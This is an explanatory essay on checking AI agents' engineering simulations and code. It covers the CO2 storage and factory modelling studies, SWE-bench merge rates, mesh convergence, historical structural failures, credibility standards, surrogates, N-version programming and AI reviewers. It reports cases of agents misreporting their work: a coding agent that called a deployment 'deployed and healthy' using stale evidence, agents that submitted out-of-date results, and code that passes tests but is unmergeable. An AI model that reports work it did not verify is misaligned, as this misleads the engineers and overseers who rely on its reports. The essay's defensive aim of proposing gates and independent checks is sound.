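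A program can easily compare inputs with a request when the request gives a number and the program can locate that number in the file. Many requirements can't be checked this way, so Taverniers and colleagues tried using a language model as a critic. They prepared 12 pairs of input files. One file in each pair contradicted an explicit requirement that the fixed checks did not cover. The critic found all 12 contradictions, but it approved only one of the 12 correct files and sent the other 11 to a person. The researchers had decided beforehand that it must approve at least 11, so they left the critic out of their main results. Nearly half of its 23 warnings were false, but a critic like this could still be useful where a missed error would have serious consequences.

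### Results that obey the wrong physics problem

Physics checks test properties that any valid solution must have, such as conservation of mass. They can't show that the simulation solved the requested problem. One request in the GEOS study called for injecting CO₂ at 2 kilograms a second for four years, then monitoring the site without injection until year ten. The agent's files set the rate at 5 or 10 kilograms a second and continued the injection after year four. At 10 kilograms a second for the full ten years, the site would receive 12.5 times the requested mass. The mass-balance check still passed because the stored CO₂ increased by the amount injected.

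Taverniers and colleagues also switched off the input checks and planted seven errors, one at a time, in a working model. Four stopped the simulator, and the physics checks caught a fifth, an impossible porosity. The other two went undetected. One was a negative density for the solid rock, which the physics checks missed because the only density they test is the fluid's.

The other error affected the caprock, the dense layer that keeps CO₂ underground. The researchers gave the caprock the same permeability as the storage rock, so fluid could flow through it just as easily and the model no longer had a seal. Over the simulated period, the results still matched those of the correct version, so someone using them to judge whether the site would leak would have had no warning.

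An input check can easily reject a negative density. The caprock error is harder to catch because the permeability value is normal for a different layer, so a program has to compare each layer's permeability with the request. One of the harness's permeability checks is much looser and passes if any value in the file is within a factor of 12 of the requested one. It would catch a mistake in units, but it does not confirm that each layer has the right value.

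Changing a simulation's numerical settings can shift its results without breaking any physical law. In one test, researchers lengthened a simulation's first time step from 1,000 to 1,000,000 seconds and turned off a feature that steadies the solver. The run passed its physics checks, but its results differed from the original by up to 8.6%, far more than the 1% they allowed. The comparison does not show how accurate the original was, which depends partly on whether its mesh was fine enough.

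### Comparing with a reference model

A *reference model* is a trusted, separately built model or solution that someone compares with the agent's model. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) used reference models to count silent errors. They developed SimuLean, a program for discrete-event simulation, which represents a factory as a series of events such as a part arriving or a machine breaking down.

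The agents received written descriptions of 18 tasks, ranging from a single machine to production lines based on published data. A separate program ran each finished model and compared it with a reference model the researchers had written. Throughput and the share of time that machines and workers were busy had to agree within 5%, and queue lengths and waiting times within 15%. The researchers fixed these margins before the main runs.

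Claude Opus 5.5 built a valid model in 93 of 108 attempts, typically in about two minutes. Of the 15 failures, two reached a limit on how much text the agent could process, and the other 13 were silent errors. Across all 243 attempts, which included a second Claude model and variations in the tools, 30 failed silently. Most attempts also had to pass an automatic gate that built the model and ran it briefly, and the gate rejected none of them.

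Half of the 30 errors were the same mistake. The agents stopped two workstations for the operator's break but left the operator assigned to a half-finished part, so the simulation counted the break as work. The operator appeared busy 94% of the time instead of 88%. The factory's output and queues were correct, so a reviewer who looked only at those would have missed the mistake.

Another nine came from one ambiguous instruction. The agents were told that demand had doubled, but the model they had to modify already included the higher demand. In all nine attempts, they doubled it again. In two attempts at a different task, the agents read minutes as hours. They found the best arrangement of storage between machines but reported a throughput 60 times too low.

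The researchers then wrote eight checks on how a model behaves. One tested that items do not disappear, and another that nobody is busy at a workstation that has stopped. Together the checks flagged 16 of the 30 silent errors, but they also wrongly flagged 21 of the 207 valid models. The check for stopped workstations found all 15 break errors without a false alarm. That result is optimistic because the researchers knew about the errors when they wrote the checks, but it suggests that companies can usefully turn each mistake they find into a permanent check.

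None of the eight checks could detect a misread request, because a factory with twice the intended demand or the wrong clock is still internally consistent.

Comparison with the reference models revealed all 30 errors, partly because the researchers counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with its reference. A separate test with 45 planted defects better shows how much the method catches. The build-and-run gate caught 4, the behaviour checks 11 and the reference comparison 32. The 13 defects that the reference comparison missed presumably changed the measured results too little to exceed the margins. Such defects may matter later. For example, if a storage area has the wrong capacity but never fills up, the error will affect the results only once demand rises.

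### When the reference is wrong

The SimuLean study also exposed an error in a published, expert-built model of a workshop that welds parts for jackets, the steel lattice foundations of offshore wind turbines. The published model gave an average of 4.84 working days per jacket. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three new models in Python from a description of the workshop. Their results agreed closely, but showed production about 6% slower than in the published model.

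Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira traced the gap to an error in the original model, which reserved a crane in the wrong part of the building during one assembly step. The corrected model gives a time of 4.98 days, and nine further models that agents built from a corrected description came within 0.4% of that figure. The error had hidden how little slack the workshop had. The workshop was meant to complete one jacket a week, but the corrected simulation meets that target in only about half of its runs.

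The written description had repeated the crane mistake, so the agent's first models contained it too. Their results disagreed with the published figure, which showed that something was wrong but not where. Finding the mistake took a stage-by-stage examination of the original, which one of the two researchers had helped to build, and that surely made the search easier. Before the correction, some of the models closest to the published figure were ones in which the agent had openly simplified the rules, so agreement with a published number can be accidental.

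Reference results can also disagree. Taverniers and colleagues reran an expert's input file for a standard CO₂ storage problem and compared the output with the official results from the same simulator. The amount of mobile CO₂ in one region differed by only 1.6% over the simulated 1,000 years, but at the end the rerun had 3.2 times as much CO₂ in the seal. The amounts were extracted differently in the two cases, which may explain some of the gap. Until someone establishes the cause, neither result is a safe standard for the amount in the seal.

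An agent built each of the first three Python models of the workshop in about 14 minutes for around US$2, so it makes sense to build a second model for an important decision. But a second model gives little protection against a misread request if another agent builds it from the same text. Nine attempts with two different language models all repeated the error of doubling the demand, and a majority vote among them would have confirmed it. It is safer to have a person who knows the real need state the main assumptions separately. For the beam, the structural engineer could write one line saying that both ends are free to rotate.

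### Compliance with a design code

Structural engineers also check a design against the limits in a building code. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*, connected an agent to a program that runs this check automatically. The agent proposes the dimensions of a beam, truss or frame, and a finite-element program calculates its stresses and deflections. The checker then lists each violation, its size and a direction for the repair, such as making the section deeper. The agent can revise the design up to ten times. Once a design complies, a further stage tries to improve it, for instance by using less material.

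Luo and colleagues tested the system on 44 cases. Without the loop, 56.8% of the designs complied with the code, whether one prompt, one agent or five agents produced them. With the loop, 98.6% complied. Six of the 440 runs still failed, all on frames with a poor basic layout that the agent could not fix by resizing the members. The system marked these designs as failed and listed the remaining violations. A harness should report failures this way so that the engineer knows which designs need attention.

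The result shows that an agent can use precise feedback to satisfy a checker, but not that the checker received the right structure. Before each analysis, the system checks that the model has nodes, properly applied loads and at least one restraint against movement. The beam with wrongly fixed ends meets all of these conditions, as well as the L/250 limit that the system applies to simply supported beams.

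With the correct supports, the loop would have shown that the IPE 300 sags too much, and the agent would have chosen a larger section. With the wrong ones, the calculated sag is so far below the limit that the improvement stage might even make the beam smaller. Over the 44 cases, the average of the lowest safety factor in each design fell from 10.4 to 6.7 as the loop removed unnecessary material. That is sensible if the models are right, but it removes spare strength that might have compensated for a modelling mistake.

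Before the calculation, the system draws the structure with its supports and loads and asks the user to confirm them, which could catch the beam error. In the experiments, however, a script gave the default answers wherever a person would normally respond, so the 98.6% doesn't measure how often a real engineer would notice the wrong supports. A code also can't supply the load the owner has in mind, such as a heavy archive on a floor that the request describes as an office.

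### Software that passes its tests

A software test checks the behaviour its author thought to test. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark, gives agents real problems from open-source projects and runs the projects' tests on the code they write. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared those test results with the judgement of the projects' maintainers. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* adds that, as a baseline, the researchers mixed in human-written changes already known to be good.

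METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would have refused about half of the agents' pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) that passed the tests, after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current ones may do better. Unlike human contributors, the agents in the study also had no chance to revise their work after a comment. The study is therefore better evidence about what the tests miss than about what agents can achieve with feedback.

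A change that maintainers refuse may still give correct results. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three AI systems in which an average of 7.8% of the changes that passed the tests were incorrect. The two studies examined different changes, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the large difference suggests that maintainers often object to something other than a wrong output.

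*SWE-Gate* (2026) gives an example from Pydantic, a Python library for validating data. A contributor's implementation of a requested feature worked but changed an interface that other programs rely on. A reviewer pointed out that this would break those programs and recommended adding a new parameter instead. The first version would have passed a test of the feature alone.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests in open-source projects are sometimes too strict, because developers wrote them to validate one particular change rather than every acceptable solution. An engineer who sees a failed test should check the test as well as the code.

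*SWE-Gate* turns reviewers' additional requirements into separate tests that a program can run. Engineers could do the same for a physical design by writing down the limits that an experienced reviewer would otherwise apply from memory. This works only for requirements that somebody has thought of. In the stent study, for example, nobody had set a limit on the crimping force.

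## When can a simulation stand in for a physical test?

A simulation can replace a physical test when engineers have compared simulations of the same kind with measurements on similar parts and know how large the error can be. Even with correct inputs, the equations may leave out something important, such as buckling, or the computer may solve them inaccurately.

### How engineers come to trust a simulation

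*Code verification* checks that a program solves its equations correctly. Engineers run the program on problems with known exact answers. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) describes the strictest version, in which engineers refine the mesh repeatedly and check that the error shrinks at the rate theory predicts. With a second-order method, halving the element size should cut the error to about a quarter. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) notes that people who build a model with commercial software sometimes pay too little attention to the software itself.

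*Solution verification* estimates the numerical error in one simulation. This error depends on the size of the elements and time steps, and on how early the solver stops improving its answer. NASA also uses this stage to catch typing mistakes, for instance by having the program log every input for someone to compare with the intended values.

Validation compares the simulation with measurements, which must be separate from any data used to adjust the model. If an agent changes a friction value until the simulation matches a bending test, it has *calibrated* the model and needs a different test to validate it.

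A *statement of uncertainty* gives the range that probably contains the true value. It has to account for the model's assumptions, numerical error and uncertainty in the inputs, such as the stiffness of a batch of steel. If the limit is 200 megapascals, a predicted stress of 196 is probably within it when the uncertainty is 1%, but at 10% the true stress could exceed the limit.

### Estimating the error from the mesh

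Suppose an agent simulates a loaded bracket on three meshes, halving the element size each time, and gets peak stresses of 180, 192 and 196 megapascals. The stress is still rising, so 196 is probably too low, and the grid convergence method estimates by how much. The NPARC Alliance, a partnership between NASA and the US Air Force on flow simulation, sets out the steps in *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*.

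The method assumes that the error is proportional to hᵖ, where h is the element size and p is the order of convergence. Call the results f₁, f₂ and f₃, from the finest mesh to the coarsest, and let r be the refinement ratio, here 2. The observed order is:

p = ln[(f₃ − f₂)/(f₂ − f₁)]/ln r = ln(12/4)/ln 2 = 1.58

The first refinement added 12 megapascals and the second added 4, a third as much. If the pattern continues, all further refinements together would add 2. The formula for the value at zero element size gives the same result:

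f₀ = f₁ + (f₁ − f₂)/(rᵖ − 1) = 196 + 4/(3 − 1) = 198

Patrick Roache proposed the grid convergence index (GCI) in *Perspective* so that engineers could report mesh studies in a uniform way. It expresses the likely error on the finest mesh as a percentage:

GCI = 1.25 × |(f₁ − f₂)/f₁|/(rᵖ − 1) = 1.25 × (4/196)/2 = 1.3%

That is a band of about 2.5 megapascals on either side of 196, which includes the extrapolated 198. The 1.25 is a safety factor. With only two meshes, engineers can't measure p, and the recommended factor rises to 3.

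This difference of a few megapascals can change whether a design passes. If the limit were 197 MPa, the bracket would pass on the finest mesh but fail on the extrapolated value, so a reviewer should see all three results.

The percentage change between two meshes is a poor substitute for the index, because anyone can make the change tiny by barely refining the mesh. The NPARC Alliance recommends a refinement ratio of at least 1.1, so that engineers can distinguish the effect of element size from other errors, such as rounding. Phillips and Roy (2014) point out that the method's extrapolation is accurate only when the meshes are fine enough for the error to follow the expected pattern.

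The usual check for this compares the index for the two finer meshes with the index for the two coarser ones, after scaling by rᵖ. A ratio near 1 is a pass, and the bracket's ratio is 1.02. But if p comes from the same three meshes, the ratio always equals f₁/f₂, so it will be close to 1 whenever the two finest results are close to each other. A fourth mesh, with elements half the size again, is a more demanding test. If the extrapolation is right, the bracket's stress on that mesh should be about 197.3 megapascals, and a result of 205 would show that it was wrong.

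At a perfectly sharp inside corner, the usual elastic equations give an infinite stress, so the computed peak keeps rising as the mesh gets finer and never converges. If an agent reports the peak from a single mesh there, the value depends mostly on the mesh.

A mesh study takes computing time. In three dimensions, halving the element size gives eight times as many elements, so one of the two-hour stent simulations would take 16 hours if the time grew in proportion to the number of elements, and longer if it grew faster. Agents can run mesh studies overnight without supervision, which removes one common excuse for skipping them.

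The index covers only the effect of element size. The beam with wrongly fixed ends would still converge, but to the wrong sag of 5.8 millimetres. Refining the mesh also does not correct a wrong load, a wrong material or an effect that the equations leave out.

### The platform base that sank

An inaccurate finite-element analysis contributed to the loss of the concrete base for Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform. On 23 August 1991, the base was almost fully submerged in a fjord near Stavanger for its final pressure tests when people on board heard a loud bang, as Lindberg recounts in *Sleipner A GBS*. Water poured in and the base sank. The accident cost about US$700 million, according to an extract, hosted by the University of Cagliari, from a report by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF.

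The base included 24 large cylindrical cells, and the failure began at a tricell, a triangular concrete frame where cells met. The analysis had underestimated the shear stress there by 47%, so the real stress was nearly twice the calculated one. Shear tends to slide one part of a wall past the next, and builders resist it with stirrups, steel links that run through the wall's thickness. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* explains that the failed wall had no stirrups because the calculated shear was so low.

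Ivar (1997), of SINTEF, attributes the loss to two simultaneous errors: the inaccurate analysis and an unfortunate arrangement of the reinforcing steel. The tricell could have resisted about 20 metres more water if the designers had continued the stirrups higher up the wall, or had made another set of steel bars about half a metre longer.

Statoil, the platform's operator, identified the tricell as the most likely cause of the sinking (Oil & Gas Journal, *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss*, 1991). The builder's investigators agreed and commissioned full-scale trials of eight test sections, which confirmed the cause (Norwegian Petroleum Museum, *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen*, 2018). Similar trials before construction could have exposed the weakness for a small fraction of what the sinking cost.

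A mesh study would probably have revealed the problem too, because the finite-element approximation itself was inaccurate. So would a hand calculation, because when water presses evenly on a wall held at both ends, each end carries about half the total force, whatever the mesh. *NBC Number 06* (2016), an exercise from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, uses the tricell as an example of a force whose size an engineer can often predict. A harness could make the same estimate with a fixed formula and stop the agent if the simulation result differed from it by more than, say, 20%.

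### The roof that sagged too much

The computer model of the Hartford Civic Center roof in Connecticut omitted something that the real roof depended on. The roof, a three-dimensional grid of steel bars called a space frame, measured about 90 by 110 metres. It collapsed under snow in January 1978, six hours after five thousand people had watched a basketball game beneath it. According to UNC Charlotte, the total load that day was below the design load.

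The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2020) reports that an independent investigation found some bars in the top layer of the roof frame were overloaded by more than 800%. These bars buckled and overloaded their neighbours, which then buckled too. The designers had analysed the roof loads only on a simplified model of the frame, which did not reveal the weak areas.

Penn State's *Hartford Civic Center* adds that the top bars along the edges had nothing to stop them bending sideways. A slender bar's buckling load falls with the square of its unsupported length, so a bar modeled with a brace at its midpoint but built without one will buckle at a quarter of the calculated load. Loomis, Loomis and colleagues thought it highly probable that the main cause was torsional buckling, in which a bar twists as it gives way. A finer mesh would not have helped if the calculation assumed that the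 bars stayed straight.

Years earlier, during construction, the inspection agency had warned the engineers that the roof was sagging excessively, and measurements showed twice the predicted amount. Citing the 1978 investigation report, Penn State says the engineers dismissed the concerns because they expected some discrepancy with the model. The measurements were in effect a validation test that the model failed. Martin and Delatte (2001), in *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse*, blame much of the collapse on overconfidence in the computer analysis.

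A company can guard against this by writing down, before a test, how far the measured value may differ from the predicted one. If the Hartford team had set a limit of 20%, for instance, they would have had to stop work until someone explained why the measured sag was twice the prediction. An agent can compare the two numbers, but it should not decide whether its own model's failure matters.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

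No simulation is trustworthy for every purpose, so recent standards tie the amount of checking to the decision the simulation informs. The best known is ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), or V&V 40, which is for medical devices. Under V&V 40, the credibility a model needs depends on how heavily people rely on it and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

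The user starts with a specific question about the real device. In a webinar, a scientist from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the example of whether an implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected radial loads. "Is the device safe?" would be too broad. The user then writes down the *context of use*, meaning what the model will contribute to the answer and what other evidence will support it.

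*Model influence* is the weight of the simulation relative to the other evidence for the decision. It is high if the simulation is the only evidence, and lower if physical fatigue tests will support the same decision. *Decision consequence* is the harm that a wrong decision could cause, from minor inconvenience to death. Together they give the model risk, which determines how rigorous each check must be. For example, the number of specimens in a validation test can range from a single sample to a statistically meaningful number.

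The FDA built on this method in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). V&V 40 implicitly assumes that companies will validate models against well-controlled laboratory tests. The FDA also describes other evidence, such as data from animals or patients, and recommends that manufacturers discuss their plan with the agency before doing the work. The guidance sets no universal level of proof, so a company can't tell from it alone whether its simulation will be enough.

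In *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, Park and Lee (2026) applied V&V 40 to one model in two roles. The plates are titanium strips that hold broken ribs together. In the first role, the simulation was the only evidence that adding screw holes would not weaken a plate, so the model's influence on the decision was high. In the second, it supplemented physical tests on plates with new curved shapes, so its influence was medium. The consequence of a wrong decision was medium in both roles, because a broken plate could injure a patient or require another operation.

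The model agreed with laboratory bending tests to within 5%. It then predicted that the extra holes would change the plate's performance by less than 0.2%. Park and Lee did not test the longer plates and say that testing them would provide complementary evidence. The case for relying on the model is still fairly good, because the longer plates belong to the same family, use the same metal and undergo the same bending test. The model provides little evidence of how well a plate will last in a patient whose ribs move with every breath, since the researchers validated it under only one static test condition.

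Their checks also show how much judgement remains. They aimed only to show that the results settled as the mesh became finer, and did not estimate the remaining error from element size. They ran five element sizes, which should have been enough to attempt a grid convergence index.

Simulation can also help choose what to test physically. ASME (2026) published a worked example in which a model identifies the worst-case size of a tibial tray, the part of an artificial knee that sits on the shinbone, for fatigue testing. An agent could do this for a large product range. The model still needs checking, because if it identifies the wrong size, the weakest one goes untested.

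NASA's current standard, first developed partly in response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, uses a similar grid of influence and consequence. Suppose a wrong decision could cause a minor injury. If the simulation is the only information available, the project is a clear candidate for following all 43 requirements. If there are some test data from the real system in its real environment, and the simulation adds only limited support, the grid gives the project no reason to follow them.

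NASA also grades validation from 0 to 4. A model reaches level 2 if its key results agree with data from a sufficiently similar system, and level 3 if they agree with data from the real system in a representative environment. Level 4 requires agreement for all outputs over the full operating range in the real environment. The standard sets no minimum level, so someone must choose one for each project.

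If a simulation model is used outside its verified and validated range, the results must carry a warning that states which limit was exceeded, by how much and with what likely effect. This requirement suits agents particularly well because a harness can attach the warning automatically when the limit is a number, such as a temperature or a wall thickness. It will be much harder to automate the decision about whether an unfamiliar shape still belongs to the validated family.

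### A novel shape on an aircraft

Section 25.307 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Proof of structure*, allows manufacturers of large aircraft to rely on structural analysis only for structures of a kind for which "experience has shown this method to be reliable". Otherwise, they must carry out tests.

*Proof of Structure* (2014), from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how to apply the rule. The guidance is not mandatory, but it describes a method the agency accepts. Simple formulas count as reliable where engineers can clearly follow the load's path through the part. Finite-element models of complex structures count as reliable only when full-scale tests have validated them. Manufacturers sort structures into three classes.

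| Class | Comparison with tested designs | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New | Significantly different shape, load paths or materials | Analysis and new strength tests |
| Similar new | Similar or comparable | Analysis, earlier tests and limited new tests |
| Derivative or similar | Nearly identical | Analysis and earlier tests |

The new tests normally go up to *limit load*, the highest load expected in service, and *ultimate load*, usually 1.5 times as much. The structure must carry limit load without harmful permanent deformation and ultimate load without failing.

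Suppose a manufacturer asks an agent to redesign the ribs inside a wing. If the agent thickens some parts and enlarges the fasteners to suit a heavier aircraft, but keeps the materials and overall geometry, the earlier tests may be enough. If it changes the rib spacing, some further testing may be needed. If it replaces a plate with a branching lattice that carries the load in an untested way, the rib is a new structure and will normally need strength tests.

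The rule applies equally to agents and people because it depends on past experience with the structure and the method of analysis. A better language model may set up the simulation more accurately, but it can't supply that experience, so people will still lack measurements showing how well such simulations predict a lattice's failure.

Requiring physical tests for designs outside a tested family could remove much of the benefit of using an agent, since these tests take far longer than simulations. A company that wants approval by analysis can limit the agent to changes within the family, such as thicknesses and fastener sizes. It can let the agent search more widely when the weight saved would justify a test. People should choose between these approaches before the search starts, because afterwards they will be tempted to describe an attractive new shape as a minor variation.

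A test can also expand what analysis may cover later. If the lattice rib behaves as predicted, the manufacturer has evidence to support using analysis for the next, nearly identical rib. If the predictions and measurements disagree, the FAA expects an investigation even if the part did not break early. Under that approach, the Hartford engineers would have had to explain, before the roof collapsed, why it sagged twice as much as predicted.

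### Learned substitutes for solvers

An agent that must wait two hours for each simulation can try only a few designs. Engineers can speed up the search with a *surrogate*, a fast approximate model. Many surrogates are neural networks trained on the results of a physics solver. They predict a quantity such as peak stress from the shape and load, often in a fraction of a second.

A surrogate copies its solver's errors. If its training data came from the middle mesh in the bracket example, it would reproduce a stress of 192 megapascals, which is 3% below the extrapolated 198. A surrogate also adds its own error, so one that is within 3% of a solver that is within 5% of the measured stress could be about 8% away from the measurement.

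NASA allows people to validate a surrogate against a more detailed simulation, but that simulation must itself meet the conditions for the level claimed for the surrogate. A surrogate therefore can't replace a test just because it agrees closely with an untested solver. The FDA guidance covers physics-based models and the physics-based parts of hybrid models, but not standalone machine-learning models, so a device manufacturer that wants to rely on a standalone model needs another basis for its argument.

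A surrogate's average error on designs it has not seen is useful, but it can be low even when a few errors are large. *Conformal prediction* uses the individual errors to put an interval around each new prediction. Suppose an engineer sets aside 99 designs, simulates each one with the full solver and ranks the surrogate's errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 6 megapascals, the interval extends 6 megapascals above and below each new prediction. For a new design drawn at random from the same population as the 99, the interval will contain the solver's answer with a probability of at least 90%.

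The guarantee covers the solver's answer, not the real part. It also assumes the design is chosen at random, while an agent chooses the one that looks best. If 1,000 shapes all have the same true peak stress of 200 megapascals, and a surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 megapascals, the lowest prediction will typically be about 168 megapascals. The effect is usually smaller in practice because errors on similar shapes tend to be related, but an agent that searches more designs has more chances to pick one whose stress the surrogate underestimates.

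Another check is to put the surrogate's predicted stresses back into the equations and test whether the forces balance throughout the part. This is fast and needs no reference solution. But a small imbalance does not directly give the error in the peak stress, and the check, like other physics checks, does not detect a wrong load or material.

Surrogates work well for narrowing thousands of candidates to a shortlist. The agent should then run the full solver on the shortlist and a mesh study on the chosen design. A novel structure may still need a physical test. If the solver's results often fall outside the surrogate's stated interval, the search has reached designs that the surrogate predicts badly, and the agent may already have discarded better ones.

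## Can the agent's own test results and reports be relied on?

An agent's results and reports are good evidence only if someone can confirm them without relying on the agent. A result may belong to an earlier version of the design, a test may contain the same mistake as the work it checks, and a report may describe work that the agent never did. The remedies are fairly simple, but a company has to build them into the harness.

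### Results from an earlier version

Suppose an agent calculates the stress in the gas vessel with a 6-millimetre wall and gets 125 megapascals, below the limit of 136. It then thins the wall to 5.4 millimetres to save steel and submits the design with the old result. The stress is now 139 megapascals, so the design fails, although the reported pass was correct for the thicker wall.

*Post-Edit Re-Verification in Simulator-Backed Engineering Agents* (Zhu, Tong and Ren, 2026) measured how often agents run a new simulation after changing a design. The study used DWSIM, a simulator for process plants, to model a gas line with a valve, a heater and separators. In each of eight cases, the valve setting was too low, so the gas left the line below its target pressure. Agents based on five of Alibaba's Qwen language models had to correct the problem. Each model tried each case three times with each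 of two prompts, for 120 runs per prompt.

Both prompts included whether the design had changed since the last simulation. One also had an instruction to request a new simulation after a change, before changing anything else. The agents did this in 94 of 120 runs with the instruction and in 32 of 120 without it, so telling them that a result was out of date was usually not enough to make them replace it.

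The instruction was not fully reliable either. Four of the models followed it in a combined 93 of 96 runs, but the fifth did so in only 1 of 24. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning and tested only one kind of fault, so other agents may do better. Still, nothing in the experiment enforced the instruction, and a company can't tell in advance which model will ignore a written rule.

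### Enforcing the rule with a gate

A digest of the design's files can serve as a *version fingerprint*, like the log digests in signed process records. The harness stores the current fingerprint with every result, and a separate program recomputes the fingerprint when the agent submits the design. A *hard gate* then rejects any result whose stored fingerprint doesn't match the recomputed one, whatever the agent says about the result.

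Zhu and colleagues' harness already linked each simulation to a fingerprint of the design and tracked which results were current. The only missing step was to reject outdated results.

The fingerprint has to cover everything that can change the result, including the loads, material data, mesh settings and solver version. If it covers only the drawing, someone can change the load file without invalidating the old result. Covering every file prevents this, but correcting a spelling mistake in a label could then force a two-hour simulation to run again. Rerunning is safer when it is quick. Otherwise, engineers can leave out fields that no calculation reads.

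The gate works best at submission. During a search, an agent may have good reason to change three dimensions before it simulates again, and stopping it after each change would waste computing time.

Software developers already run into outdated evidence. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that released a fix and reported the live service as "deployed and healthy". The healthy result was real, but it came from the previous version, and the new one had not started. A program could have found the problem by comparing two version numbers.

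### Separately written programs with the same faults

A fingerprint doesn't help when the test is wrong. An agent that misreads a requirement will write the misreading into its tests, as with the vessel whose maximum pressure the agent took to be 10 bar. One remedy could be to have someone else do the work again and compare the answers. Software engineers do this in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program and the system uses the majority's answer. The benefit depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

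Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently of one another. Twenty-seven students at two universities each worked separately to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a trusted reference program.

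Twenty-three of the programs gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests, based on their individual failure rates. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many.

About half the faults appeared in more than one program. For instance, three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem might be harder than others, so that people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

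They also warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of describing it inaccurately.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents in place of students. It used three programming languages and 23 language models from several developers. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115.

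The most common mistake was again in the geometry. Under the specification, the program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so it has to find the smallest circle that encloses them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For points at (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), the smallest enclosing circle has radius 5, while the circle through all three has radius 13. Agents from different developers made this mistake in all three languages.

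Ron and colleagues also took a majority vote in every group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They call this strong evidence for the method, but one very poor program caused 56% of all the single-program failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. Voting didn't help where two of the three shared a mistake, and the worst groups still failed on 419 tests.

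Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) also found a modest benefit in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five versions raised the share of fully correct answers from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement expected if the versions had failed independently, and that proportion fell below 30% when one model wrote all the versions. An engineer who wants a second version would therefore do better to have a different model write it.

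### How far to trust agreement between models

Models also share mistakes outside programming. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

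Rough estimates show a similar pattern. Engineers often check whether a simulation result is sensible by estimating the quantity to the nearest power of ten. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that small language models err on the same estimates in the same direction, and that their errors are no more alike within a model family than across families. Averaging several models' estimates is therefore a weak check, and a fixed formula is better when one exists.

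More capable models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate overall. This may be because accurate models get the easy questions right, so their remaining mistakes are on questions that are difficult or misleading for all of them.

An engineer should give little weight to agreement between two agents. Disagreement is more useful, because at least one must be wrong and the difference shows where to look. In the factory study, the researchers found a misplaced crane because three models differed from the published one.

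### AI reviewers

An agent can also review another agent's work, and companies increasingly use such reviewers because people can't keep up with the volume. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested such a reviewer on 90 software changes written by agents. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and a later recheck. The reviewer could read the code and write and run its own tests.

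At its highest effort setting in the study, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 25 of the 55 wrong changes, compared with 37 at its lowest. It rejected only 2 of the 35 correct changes at either setting. Two smaller Claude models accepted at least as many wrong changes at high effort. True performance may be better, because the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stronger test checked for 32 of the 55 wrong changes.

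If one change in six is wrong, accepting only the changes approved by a reviewer like Opus at high effort raises the share that are correct from 83% to 91%. Each review cost about 12 cents, so it is worth running, but it is far too weak to be the only check on a design that could hurt someone.

False information about code can make a reviewer worse at finding flaws. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models audit C and C++ functions for security flaws, using notes from an analysis program, some of which were false. False notes that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes that a check was missing did no significant harm, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

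Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. One model's accuracy rose by 12 points when a separate call first tested each note against the code and showed the auditor which notes had failed. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant. In an engineering review, a statement such as "the mesh has converged" is worth testing separately in the same way, since a reviewer may otherwise accept it without looking at the three mesh results.

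### When only an outside specification helps

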